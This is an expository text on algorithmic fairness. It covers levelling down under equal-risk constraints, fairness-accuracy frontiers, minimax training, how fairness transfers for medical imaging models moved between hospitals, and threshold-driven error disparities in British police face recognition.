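Parity triples the overall error rate and makes no one better off, so it is a pure case of levelling down. Starting from the best model, the hospital could reach parity only by making more errors for the 80% of patients whom it can predict well, for instance by reversing a random 28% of its predictions for them.

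The example assumes that the model's inputs identify each patient's group, as Than's first theorem does. If they don't, or if the team can use only a limited class of models, Than shows that the same bound holds with $R^*$ as the lowest risk any allowed model achieves for the group. A better class of models could then reduce the extra risk that parity requires.

Than also argues that finite training data make disparity unavoidable even when a perfect rule exists. By the theorem, for any training method there is a noise-free population in which the expected ratio, with a minimum value imposed on its denominator, is at least 1/4. But a ratio of 1 is perfect equality, so this lower bound does not rule out equal risk.

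### Noise in one group and a rule that can't see the group

Requiring parity can raise the error rate even more when the model has no access to group membership. In an example from *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026), there are two equally large groups, and half of the people in each have a positive label. A signal indicates each person's label, and a rule turns the signal into a prediction. Suppose the signal is wrong for 5% of people in each group. A rule that predicts whatever label the signal indicates then has an error rate of 5% and satisfies equalized odds.

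Now suppose the signal is always right in one group and wrong for 10% of the other. Following it still gives an average error rate of 5% but violates equalized odds. Let a group-blind rule predict "positive" with probability $p_1$ after a positive signal and $p_0$ after a negative one. Among people whose true label is negative, the rule predicts "positive" for a share $p_0$ of the first group and $0.9p_0+0.1p_1$ of the second. Equalized odds requires these shares to be equal, which happens only if $p_0=p_1$. The rule then ignores the signal, and its error rate is 50%.

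Risk parity, usually a weaker requirement, has the same effect here. If the blind rule's error rate is $e$ in the clean group, it is $e+0.1(1-2e)$ in the noisy group. These are equal only when $e=50\%$, which is no better than guessing. Even a noise level of 1% in one group would force the rule's error rate to 50%. Allowing a gap of five percentage points helps somewhat, since the blind rule can then lower its error rates to 25% in the clean group and 30% in the noisy group.

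A rule that uses group membership can do much better. It can follow the signal in the noisy group and reverse it for a random 10% of the clean group. Both groups then have an error rate of 10%, and equalized odds holds. This is still levelling down, because the clean group's error rate rises from zero and the noisy group gains nothing. But the overall error rate is 10%, compared with 50% when the rule can't use group membership, so that restriction accounts for 40 percentage points of the error.

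### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Equal risk does only harm in all of these examples, but this isn't true in general. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, describe when it does only harm. They represent each model as a point whose coordinates are its risks for two groups, as in the risk profiles of Maity and colleagues. Their *fairness-accuracy frontier* contains every model that no other model beats. One model beats another if its risk is no higher for either group, the gap between its two risks is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is strictly smaller.

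The shape of the frontier depends on the model that is best for group A and the model that is best for group B. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) summarises the result and develops methods for estimating the frontier from data. The inputs are *group-balanced* if each group has the lower risk under its own best model. They are *group-skewed* if the same group has the lower risk under both. For example, the risks for A and B might be:

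| Inputs | Best model for A | Best model for B | Equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced | 10% / 30% | 25% / 15% | 20% / 20% or lower |
| Group-skewed | 5% / 40% | 15% / 30% | 30% / 30% or higher |

With group-balanced inputs, the equal-risk point lies between the two groups' best models. A team can reach it by using B's best model for a random two-thirds of cases and A's best model for the rest. Moving from A's best model to equal risk lowers B's risk by at least ten points. The frontier here is the ordinary *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that can't be improved for one group without harming the other.

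With group-skewed inputs, moving from A's best model to B's best model still lowers B's risk. At that point B's risk is as low as it can be but still higher than A's, so narrowing the gap further requires raising A's risk, and may raise B's too. Liang and colleagues keep the models that do this on the frontier because their gap is smaller, though someone who cares only about the groups' risks would never choose them.

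If the model receives the group as an input, it can apply the best model for each group to that group's members. In the skewed example, it reaches 5% for A and 30% for B, and the rest of the frontier is a straight line from there to 30% for both. Every step along that line is levelling down, because it makes predictions worse for A without improving them for B. The hospital in the example above is on such a line.

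Whether a team benefits from knowing the group can depend on the trade-off it wants. In the balanced example, knowing the group lets the team reach risks of 10% and 15%, or 15% for both, and every group-blind model is worse than some point on this new frontier. In the skewed example, B's best blind model, with risks of 15% and 30%, already lies on the new frontier, so a team that wants exactly that trade-off loses nothing by ignoring the group. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* reports that, in general, excluding the group makes the whole frontier strictly worse only if the inputs are strictly group-balanced.

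### The optimal classifier under accuracy parity

The optimal classifiers also show this difference. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) derives them for several fairness criteria, including accuracy parity, for any number of groups, whether the criterion must hold exactly or only within a tolerance. Without a fairness constraint, the classifier with the lowest error rate predicts "positive" whenever the probability of a positive label is above one half. Under accuracy parity, the threshold varies from case to case.

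For two groups and a group-blind classifier, let $q_z(x)$ be the probability that a person with inputs $x$ belongs to group $z$, and let $\eta_z(x)$ be the probability of a positive label for such a person in that group. The result then reduces to predicting "positive" when

$$\sum_z w_z\,q_z(x)\,\big[\eta_z(x)-\tfrac12\big]>0,$$

where the weights $w_z$ are chosen to make the error rates equal. Ties may need a random decision. With equal positive weights, this is the ordinary classifier. A larger weight for group B makes the classifier follow B's pattern where the two groups' patterns conflict.

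Positive weights are enough to equalize the error rates when the inputs are group-balanced. With group-skewed inputs, group A may still have the lower error rate even when its weight is zero. Its weight must then be negative, which means the optimal classifier under the constraint is chosen partly to increase errors on group A.

If group membership is an input to the classifier, only one term of the sum remains for each person, so multiplying it by a positive weight leaves the threshold at one half in both groups. Moving the threshold in either group would only raise that group's error rate. Requiring accuracy parity between groups with unequal noise therefore doesn't help the team choose better thresholds, and only determines how many errors to add for the easier group.

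### Estimating the frontier from limited data

A team that has picked a point on the frontier still has to train a model that reaches it. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how far a model trained on limited data falls short of the frontier. In their setting, two groups have different linear relationships between inputs and outcomes, but the team must use one linear model for everyone. They note that US lending law is commonly read as requiring this. If the groups don't differ too much in noise, then the inputs are group-balanced, and the team can reach any point on the frontier by minimising a weighted average of the two squared-error risks.

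Limited data affect the groups unevenly. Suppose a single input has variance one in both groups, its effect on the outcome is 1 in the red group and 2 in the blue group, and the team weights the groups equally. The best shared estimate of the effect is then 1.5, which puts each group's risk 0.25 above its own minimum. But the team also has to estimate the variances. If the input's variance in the sample happens to be 1.5 times as large for the red group as for the blue group, the estimate becomes 1.4, even if the team knows both effects exactly. The excess risk is then 0.16 for the red group and 0.36 for the blue group. The average rises from 0.25 to 0.26, so a team that monitored only the average would hardly notice.

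Fallah and colleagues show that this error grows with the difference between the groups' effects and disappears when the effects are the same. A team can avoid the error if it already knows how the inputs vary in each group, as a lender might if it has data on all applicants but repayment records for only a few. The team should then collect more outcomes from a group if its outcomes are noisier, its inputs vary more or it has more weight in the team's objective. If the team has to learn everything from the same sample and the groups are very different, it should collect similar amounts of data from both, even if it cares more about one of them.

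Another bound covers the error along the whole frontier at once. The gap between the risks a team aims for and the risks it gets shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the group sample sizes, so halving it takes about four times as much data from each group.

### Minimax group fairness

The main alternative to equal risk is to make the worst-off group's risk as low as possible and accept whatever gap remains. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, also require the model to lie on the Pareto frontier, where no group's risk can be lowered without raising another's. They call this avoiding "unnecessary harm".

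As with constant-risk estimates, no equal-risk model has lower risk for any group than this minimax model, and any equal-risk model on the Pareto frontier is itself minimax. If no equal-risk model is on the frontier, a policymaker who insists on equality can start from the minimax model and raise the other groups' risks to match the highest. Martinez and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers.

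Their training method repeatedly reweights the groups. It trains a model, identifies the groups whose risk is at least as high as the lowest worst-group risk found so far, gives those groups more weight and trains again. They tested it on the same hospital's records as Chen and colleagues, again predicting deaths from notes. There were eight groups, defined by age (adult or senior), ethnicity (white or nonwhite) and whether the patient died. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* reports these accuracies:

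| Training method | All patients | Average of the groups | Worst group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then equalized | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

The plain model was hardly more accurate than predicting survival for everyone, which would have been right for 88.6% of patients. It correctly predicted only about a fifth of the deaths among older patients. Minimax training raised the worst group's accuracy to 72.6%, nearly six points above equal sampling, but it also produced many more false alarms among survivors.

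The last row is an example of levelling down. Equalizing the minimax model's accuracies lowered overall accuracy by 3.8 points and did not help the worst group. A gap of 11.4 points remained in the test data, partly because the smallest group had only 0.4% of the patients and its measured accuracy fluctuated widely. The equalizing step also requires each patient's group, which here includes whether the patient will die, so no hospital could use it for real predictions.

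Because the groups also depend on the outcome, the experiment mostly concerns the balance between missed deaths and false alarms, and much less age or ethnicity. On the Adult data, where the groups were men and women, minimax training changed very little. A logistic regression's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.0% for men and fell from 92.3% to 91.9% for women. If men's incomes are noisier, as Chen and colleagues estimated, reweighting can't do much to narrow the accuracy gap.

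### When ordinary training is already minimax

Martinez and colleagues' theory explains why reweighting sometimes has no effect. With enough data and a flexible model, each group's squared-error risk is its noise plus the average squared distance between the best prediction for that group and the shared model's prediction. The group weights affect only this distance. If the inputs reveal the group, the model can make the best prediction for every group at once, so the distance is zero whatever the weights are. The distance is also zero if the group adds no information about the label beyond the inputs.

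Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for the training data under any loss in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* They assume that a function in the model class can identify each person's group, and that the class allows a model to use one rule for one group and another rule for the rest. Unrestricted decision trees and large neural networks meet the second condition. If plain training produced a model that was not the best for some group, replacing its predictions for that group with those of the group's best model would give another model in the class with lower overall risk. But plain training minimises overall risk, so its model must already be optimal for every group, and therefore minimax.

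If the inputs identify only some members of a group, and do so without mistakes, plain training is still optimal for those members. Singh and colleagues also cite several earlier comparisons in which minimax methods did no better than plain training for flexible models. They recommend trying plain training first, because minimax problems are harder to solve.

The intensive-care experiment is an exception that fits the theory. Nobody can tell from the notes with certainty who will die, so the model can't identify groups defined partly by that outcome, and a patient's group adds information about the label. This is why the choice of weights mattered so much. Plain training can also fail on new patients when a group is so small that the network memorises its training cases.

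A model that is minimax over groups has the lowest possible worst-case risk across mixtures of those groups, but this guarantee doesn't cover correlation shifts. If the model identifies each group and applies the best rule for it, it will use any difference in prevalence between groups, just as the pneumonia model relied on the patient's sex.

### The dispute over levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell made the most prominent case against levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that many fairness methods achieve equality by making some or even all groups worse off, and that researchers rarely measure or justify this harm. They propose replacing equal error rates with minimum performance standards that a model must meet for every group. Singh and colleagues, including Russell, raise the same worry about equal-error methods in their paper.

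The levelling-down objection is strong in intensive care. If a model fails to warn doctors about a dying patient, the family is not comforted to learn that the model now misses just as many patients from other groups. An egalitarian can accept this and still hold that a gap is bad in itself. On this view, levelling down improves the distribution of errors in one respect, though usually not overall. The hospital with error rates of 30% and 5% should then keep the gap rather than level down, but regard it as a wrong that the hospital has reason to correct, even if noise causes it.

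The egalitarian's case is stronger when people compete for something, as when a hospital uses predictions to allocate a small number of beds. More accurate predictions for one group may help its members get beds at the expense of equally sick patients from the other. Making those predictions less accurate could then help the other group, so requiring equal risk would not be levelling down with respect to who gets treated. Whether it helped would depend on how the hospital used the scores, which can't be determined from error rates alone.

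Another reply is that requiring equal risk pushes developers to collect better data. In the example with error rates of 30% and 5%, suppose a new laboratory test would reduce the hard group's irreducible error to 20%. The overall error rate would fall from 10% to 8% without a parity requirement, and from 30% to 20% with one. A developer who cares only about overall accuracy therefore gains five times as much from the test under parity. Chen and colleagues found several gaps that more cases or better inputs seemed likely to narrow, so this pressure could sometimes be useful.

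But the pressure works only if the developer improves the data instead of releasing the degraded model. Patients in the easier group get worse predictions until the better data arrive, or permanently if no useful test exists. A limit of 20% on any group's error rate would give the developer the same reason to obtain the test, without rewarding extra errors for anyone. The regulator would have to choose the limit, which might block a useful model if the noise turned out to be irreducible. For a task like predicting deaths, a limit still seems a better way to apply pressure than requiring equal risk.

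## Medical imaging models moved to another hospital

Hospitals often use models trained elsewhere on other patients. One reason to want equal risk was that a guarantee about a model's risk in one population would also hold in another. Medical images are a good way to test this because hospitals in several countries have published large collections of them.

### When only prevalence changes

Suppose a disease's prevalence among men or women differs between two hospitals, but X-rays of sick women, healthy women, sick men and healthy men each have the same distribution at both hospitals. Any fixed classifier then keeps its true and false positive rates in each group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that equalized odds therefore carries over to the new hospital. Violations carry over too, so a model that misses 5% of sick men and 15% of sick women at one hospital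 will miss the same percentages at the other.

Measures that combine results for sick and healthy patients, such as a group's error rate, can still change with prevalence, as they did for the eye clinic's lesion model. Suppose a model misses 10% of sick patients and flags 20% of healthy ones in both sexes. Half of the patients at each hospital are women. The disease is equally common in both sexes at hospital 1 but much more common in men at hospital 2.

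| Women / men | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2, same images | Hospital 2, poorer images of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% / 20% | 10% / 50% | 10% / 50% |
| Sick patients missed | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 30% / 20% |
| Error rate | 18% / 18% | 19% / 15% | 28% / 15% |
| Flagged patients who are sick | 53% / 53% | 33% / 82% | 25% / 82% |
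| Error rate, both sexes together | 18% | 17% | 21.5% |

With the same images, the model satisfies equalized odds at both hospitals but risk parity only at hospital 1. At hospital 2, unlike at hospital 1, most flagged men are sick but most flagged women are not.

The overall error rate changes because the disease is more common overall at hospital 2. Tan and colleagues likewise guarantee constant risk for text classifiers only if the label's overall frequency stays the same. If 5% of women and 35% of men were sick at hospital 2, the overall prevalence would be 20%, as at hospital 1. The overall error rate would then be 18% again, although the rate would be 19.5% for women and 16.5% for men.

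In the last column, the images of women are harder to read, so the model raises more false alarms for them. A team that saw only the error rates of 28% and 15% might attribute the whole gap to prevalence, which accounts for 4 of the 13 points. Reporting missed cases and false alarms separately for each group would show where the other 9 points come from.

Real hospitals differ in more than prevalence. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that, at outside hospitals, some models lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear.

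### Fairness at home and elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, one for each combination of four tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or the absence of any abnormality. They then tested the networks on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Prevalence varied widely, with collapsed lungs in 3.4% of the Boston images, 0.3% of the Spanish ones and 28.4% of one collection from Maryland.

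They measured fairness as the gap between two groups in the share of sick patients the model misses. This gap compares risk among patients with the same label, so it should transfer to another hospital if only prevalence changes.

On the Boston images, plain training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Several other methods reduced such gaps with little loss of AUROC. One was DANN, which trains a network so that a second network can't recover a patient's group from its features. Yang and colleagues also tested models on skin and eye images, but only on images from the same collections used for training. On 6,800 eye images, the rate of missed eye disease differed by 43 percentage points between age groups and by 3 points between the sexes. On 32,259 skin images, the gaps were under 2 points.

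The X-ray networks with higher AUROC in Boston also had higher AUROC elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the networks' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race. It was negative for five combinations and weakly positive for three. Where it was negative, picking the fairest network in Boston would tend to give a less fair one elsewhere.

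The choice of threshold may explain some of this. Yang and colleagues apparently set a new threshold for each dataset by maximising the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and depends on prevalence. A change in prevalence could therefore change the threshold and the gap, even if each kind of patient looked the same across datasets.

They also split the gap in error rates between groups at a new hospital into the gap at the original hospital and the difference in how much the move changed each group's error rate. One network, moved from California to Boston, had almost no gap between the sexes in California. In Boston, the share of ill patients it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points. Removing the gap at the original hospital can't prevent a move from raising one group's error rate more than another's.

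### Choosing a model before the move

A team often has to choose a model before it has any data from the new hospital. Yang and colleagues discarded networks with much lower AUROC than the best plain network, then compared eight ways to choose among the rest using only data from the original hospital. They scored each method by how much the chosen network's gap at the new hospital exceeded the smallest gap any network achieved there, averaged over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute.

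Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about the patient's group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups at the original hospital. Among the training methods, DANN, which also works by removing information about the group, transferred best.

The evidence for this rule is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues report a p-value below $10^{-90}$, but a rank test on 42 settings can't produce one that small, so they must have applied the test to bootstrap resamples, and the analyst chooses how many of those to draw. The rule also has no theoretical guarantee, since signs of disease alone can reveal the group, as they did with pneumonia.

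Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found an exception. They trained classifiers on features from Rad-DINO, a foundation model (a large pre-trained network that teams can adapt to many tasks). Features from its early layers revealed the least about race but gave the largest gaps in AUROC between subgroups. All their data came from the Boston hospital, so this doesn't refute the rule for transfer. Still, a team can't assume that features with little information about race will give small gaps.

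### Several shifts at once

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a service covering 17 sites in two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1 percentage point on new US cases and 13 percentage points on 1,843 cases from Colombia, where accuracy was 82% for adults under 30 and 69% for patients over 65.

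To find out what had changed, they drew a causal graph in which age and sex affect the skin condition, and all three affect the photographs. They then tested each part of the graph for differences between the two countries, weighting the data so that the causes of that part had the same distribution in both. They found differences in every part:

- The Colombian patients were older.
- Three conditions differed in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex.
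- The photographs differed even after adjusting for condition, age and sex. Among older women with one type of skin growth, for example, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US.

The last difference is enough to break the guarantee for equalized odds.

On 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, the age gap was 21 points. For the same type of skin growth alone, it was 32 points, compared with 4 in the US, so a different mix of conditions can't fully explain the gap. Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian data to the training set, roughly doubling its size. When they counted only the model's first guess, the age gap in Colombia was about 11 points with or without the extra data.

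Their other model used health records to predict which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. They trained it on patients in a Boston hospital's general units and tested it on patients in the cardiac units. The pattern of accuracy across age groups changed, although the largest gap was about 7 points in both settings, which could make the transfer look successful. In the general units, the model was 5 points less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for those under 30, but in the cardiac units it was slightly more accurate for the older group.

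Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap in those units to 0.8 points, but in the cardiac units the accuracy gap grew to 11.4 points and the equalized-odds gap grew from 0.05 to 0.16. Cardiac patients differed from the others in their existing illnesses and treatments, even after adjusting for age and sex, so a correction based on the general units did not work for them. The underlying cause was probably that the patients were admitted for different reasons, which the model did not have as an input.

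One proposed remedy is to use only inputs that meet the conditions for transfer, but there may be no such inputs when several relationships shift together. Schrouff and colleagues instead recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used and monitoring its fairness after deployment.

### Shared thresholds and pooled hospitals

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) studied 133 classifiers built on 13 public image encoders, including foundation models. They used 702,206 chest, skin and eye images from ten collections. They trained the classifiers on several collections at once, so the study compares gaps across hospitals but doesn't test moving a model to a hospital absent from its training data.

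In the Boston X-rays, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups for 107 of 117 classifiers, with a median gap of 12 percentage points. In the Californian X-rays, they differed for 54 classifiers, with a median gap of 6 points. No classifier had a significant racial gap in AUROC at either hospital. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the most missed disease, as happens when one group's scores are lower overall and every group has the same threshold.

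Separate thresholds might therefore narrow the gaps without retraining, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this. Pre-training on racially balanced images did not narrow them, and even an encoder with random weights produced gaps of about the same size. Since the gaps were twice as large in Boston as in California, thresholds chosen for one hospital might not suit the other.

Testing on the hospitals' combined data raised the median gap in false positive rates to 21 points and the number of classifiers with a significant racial gap in AUROC to 40. All the Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from California, so differences between the hospitals could appear as differences between races.

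Age gaps were more persistent. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by age for 64 of the 117 classifiers. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) also found age gaps when it tested six foundation models that link images with text.

### How many patients a test needs

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit can find no gap simply because a group is too small. Only sick patients provide information about missed disease, so the effective sample size is the number of sick patients in the smaller group. If two groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ sick patients and the model detects a share $s$ of them, the smallest gap that a standard test will find 80% of the time is about

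$$2.8\sqrt{s(1-s)\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)}.$$

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 2,000 patients, 400 of them from a minority, and 10% of each group are sick. That gives 160 sick patients in the majority and 40 in the minority. If the model detects 80% of the sick, the smallest detectable gap between the groups' detection rates is 20 percentage points. For a false positive rate of 20%, the same formula gives 7 points, because there are more healthy patients (1,440 and 360). This difference in precision may partly explain why Lotfinia and colleagues found significant racial gaps in false alarms but none in missed disease within either hospital.

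The formula treats every case as independent, but many patients have several X-rays. To see how much this matters, Lotfinia and colleagues assigned races to patients at random, so that any gap was due to chance. A test that treated the images as independent found a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time. When they resampled whole patients, this fell to 5%, the expected rate.

Comparing the best group with the worst adds another problem, because chance makes the measured difference positive even if the model works equally well for everyone. In Boston, the median racial gap in AUROC was 0.060, and chance would produce a gap of about 0.046. But the lack of significant gaps doesn't rule out real ones, because a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant.

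Very small groups may be impossible to assess this way. In simulations, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) detected a 15-point gap in 9% of runs when a group had 5 members, compared with 95% when it had 120. It recommends reporting the smallest detectable gap and treating very small groups as unresolved. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) identifies group sizes below which tests of demographic parity cannot detect any gap, however large.

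Testing many groups makes gaps harder to detect. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 comparisons, this would raise the smallest detectable gap in the example from 20 to 27 points. The correction reduces false alarms, but it also makes an unfair model more likely to pass.

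### Showing that a gap is small

A team that wants to claim invariance needs an equivalence test. The team chooses the largest gap it would tolerate, say 5 points, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and 5 points. If the hospital in the example observed a 2-point gap in the share of sick patients detected, the interval would run from about −10 to 14 points, which is consistent with both perfect equality and a serious disparity.

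Even if the true gap were zero, the hospital would need about 1,100 sick patients in each group to have an 80% chance of passing this test. At 10% prevalence, that means 11,000 patients in each group. Lotfinia and colleagues call for such tests on larger groups of patients, with the margin fixed in advance.

Testing more patients from the same hospitals can't show how a model will perform at others. Suppose a team tests five hospitals drawn at random from the family and finds a small gap in each. At 95% confidence, the gap could still be large in up to 45% of hospitals, because five random draws would all miss those hospitals with probability $0.55^5$, or about 5%. To lower this limit to 5% of hospitals, the team would need to test 59 and find a small gap in all of them. These figures assume random sampling, but hospitals that publish their images aren't a random sample.

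A team with data from only a few hospitals can compensate by making an assumption about how hospitals differ. If images from patients with the same label and group have the same distribution at every hospital, the team can estimate the model's error rate for each combination of label and group at one hospital, then calculate its risk at any prevalence. The team can check this assumption by comparing patients with the same label and group across hospitals.

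The choice of test data limits what a team can check. *FairFedMed* (2025) includes a benchmark with 10,000 X-rays each from the Boston and Californian collections, sampled so that disease is equally common in both. This makes the effects of different patients and imaging methods easier to see, but the benchmark can't show what happens when prevalence changes.

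## Police face recognition: one threshold, unequal error rates

Lotfinia and colleagues found that medical imaging classifiers could rank patients about equally well in every racial group and still raise more false alarms for some groups, because they used one threshold for everyone. The software British police use to search for faces has the same problem. In 2024, police chiefs raised its threshold to reduce the disparity, then reversed the decision a month later because forces were getting fewer leads.

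### How one threshold gives unequal error rates

An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, as a *probe image*. The software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the list for each face in a database, and gives each pair a similarity score. It then returns the highest-scoring faces as candidates, usually only those above a threshold. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, explains that users can adjust the threshold to trade one kind of error against the other.

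If the person in the probe image isn't in the database, any candidate the software returns is a *false match*. A *missed match* occurs when the person is in the database but the software doesn't return their picture. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) measures the two error rates separately, each as a share of the searches in which that error is possible. In the earlier sections' terms, the label is whether the person is in the database, and separation requires both error rates to be equal across groups.

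With a single threshold, false-match rates differ when pairs of pictures of different people tend to score higher in one group than in another. Suppose the highest score that a search gives to a wrong person is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, around a mean of 0.60 in group A and 0.65 in group B. With a threshold of 0.70, the false-match rates are 2.3% for A and 15.9% for B. With a threshold of 0.80, they are 0.003% and 0.13%. Raising the threshold shrinks the gap from 13.6 percentage points to about 0.13, but increases the ratio from 7 to 43.

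A threshold of zero would also make the rates equal, because every search for someone outside the database would return wrong people. NIST associates this setting with investigations, in which a person reviews the list of candidates.

Raising the threshold loses true matches, since two pictures of the same person can score low if one is blurred or many years old. No threshold can eliminate both missed matches and false matches. In a collection of 12 million mugshots, some pairs of pictures under different names scored as high as pairs of the same person. Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, lists twins, siblings and people recorded under two identities as causes.

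### The American evidence

NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects made the problem widely known. It found that false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that search software from six suppliers had no detectable demographic differences in false positives, and that more accurate algorithms generally had smaller differences. The association represents the industry, but it acknowledges that most of the algorithms produced more false positives for some groups.

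Large ratios persist in newer software. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face-comparison software vendor CaraComp, relays a Federation of American Scientists figure that apparently comes from NIST's continuing tests. In March 2025, even the best system had a false-match rate for West African women over 65 that was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This figure compares two narrow groups and covers only false matches. It could also describe a system that rarely makes mistakes, such as one with 358 false matches per million comparisons for the women and one per million for the men.

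### Testing the British system

The Police National Database contains about 19 million pictures of people taken in custody, and police search it about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The search uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory tested that version on pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, plus some police cadets (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The test database had about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

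Without a threshold, the top candidate was the right person in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database, so there was almost no room for differences between groups. The differences appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold:

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches, everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| False matches, Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
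| False matches, white women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Missed matches, everyone | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Missed matches, Black men | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 17.0% |
| Missed matches, Asian men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

When the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap between the false-match rates for Black and white women fell from 57 percentage points to 10, but the ratio of the two rates rose from about 5 to about 100. Raising the threshold to 0.90 equalised false-match rates by eliminating false matches, but it made the rates of missed matches unequal. The software missed 17% of the true matches for Black men and only 1% for Asian men.

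The ratio of 100 is much less certain than the gap. At the 0.80 threshold, the false-match rate for all white volunteers was 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04%, as we would see if one person accounted for all of their false matches. With one more such person, the ratio might have halved. The rate for Black women was clearly higher than the rate for white volunteers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 15%.

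The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match affects the person in the database whom the software wrongly lists. It doesn't directly harm the unknown person in the probe image, who usually belongs to the same group. How often people in each group are wrongly listed also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated this effect for probe images with the same mix of ethnicity and gender as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the wrong top candidates, though they were about 1% of those arrested. White men would be 29%, though they were 69% of those arrested.

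These percentages depend on the size of the test database and on its makeup, in which every group was equally large. If each comparison had the same small, independent chance of a false match, a false-match rate of 2.7% in a search of 180,000 pictures would rise to about 94% in a search of 19 million. The true increase is probably smaller, because some faces produce far more false matches than others, but a police force can't assume that the laboratory's error rates apply to its own searches.

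### Three remedies compared

The laboratory reported enough detail to compare a higher common threshold with separate thresholds for each group. The last row of this table uses a threshold of 0.75 for white men, 0.80 for white women and Black men, and 0.85 for Black women and all Asian people. The averages weight the six groups equally.

| Threshold | False matches, average / worst group | Missed matches, average / worst group |
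|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for everyone | 3.1% / 9.9% | 0.9% / 1.4% |
| 0.85 for everyone | 0.3% / 1.2% | 2.4% / 4.7% |
| 0.90 for everyone | 0.0% / 0.0% | 8.1% / 17.0% |
| Separate thresholds | 0.6% / 1.6% | 1.1% / 2.0% |

Compared with a common threshold of 0.80, separate thresholds remove four-fifths of the false matches and raise the rate of missed matches by only 0.2 percentage points. A common threshold is less efficient because it must be high enough for the group with the most false matches. White men had no false matches at 0.80, so raising the threshold to 0.90 only increases their missed matches, from 1.2% to 9.5%. This isn't levelling down, because the higher threshold does benefit other groups.

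Separate thresholds would help less in practice than in the table, because these ones were tuned on the same few dozen people per group used to evaluate them. They would also be awkward to use, because an officer would have to guess an unknown suspect's ethnicity from the picture. Police could instead set the threshold by each candidate's recorded ethnicity and gender, which would have a similar effect because most candidates belong to the same group as the probe. But they would then be applying a different standard of evidence to people explicitly because of their race. There would also be no obvious threshold for people of mixed or other ethnicity, who made up 24 of the volunteers and had no group of their own among the custody pictures.

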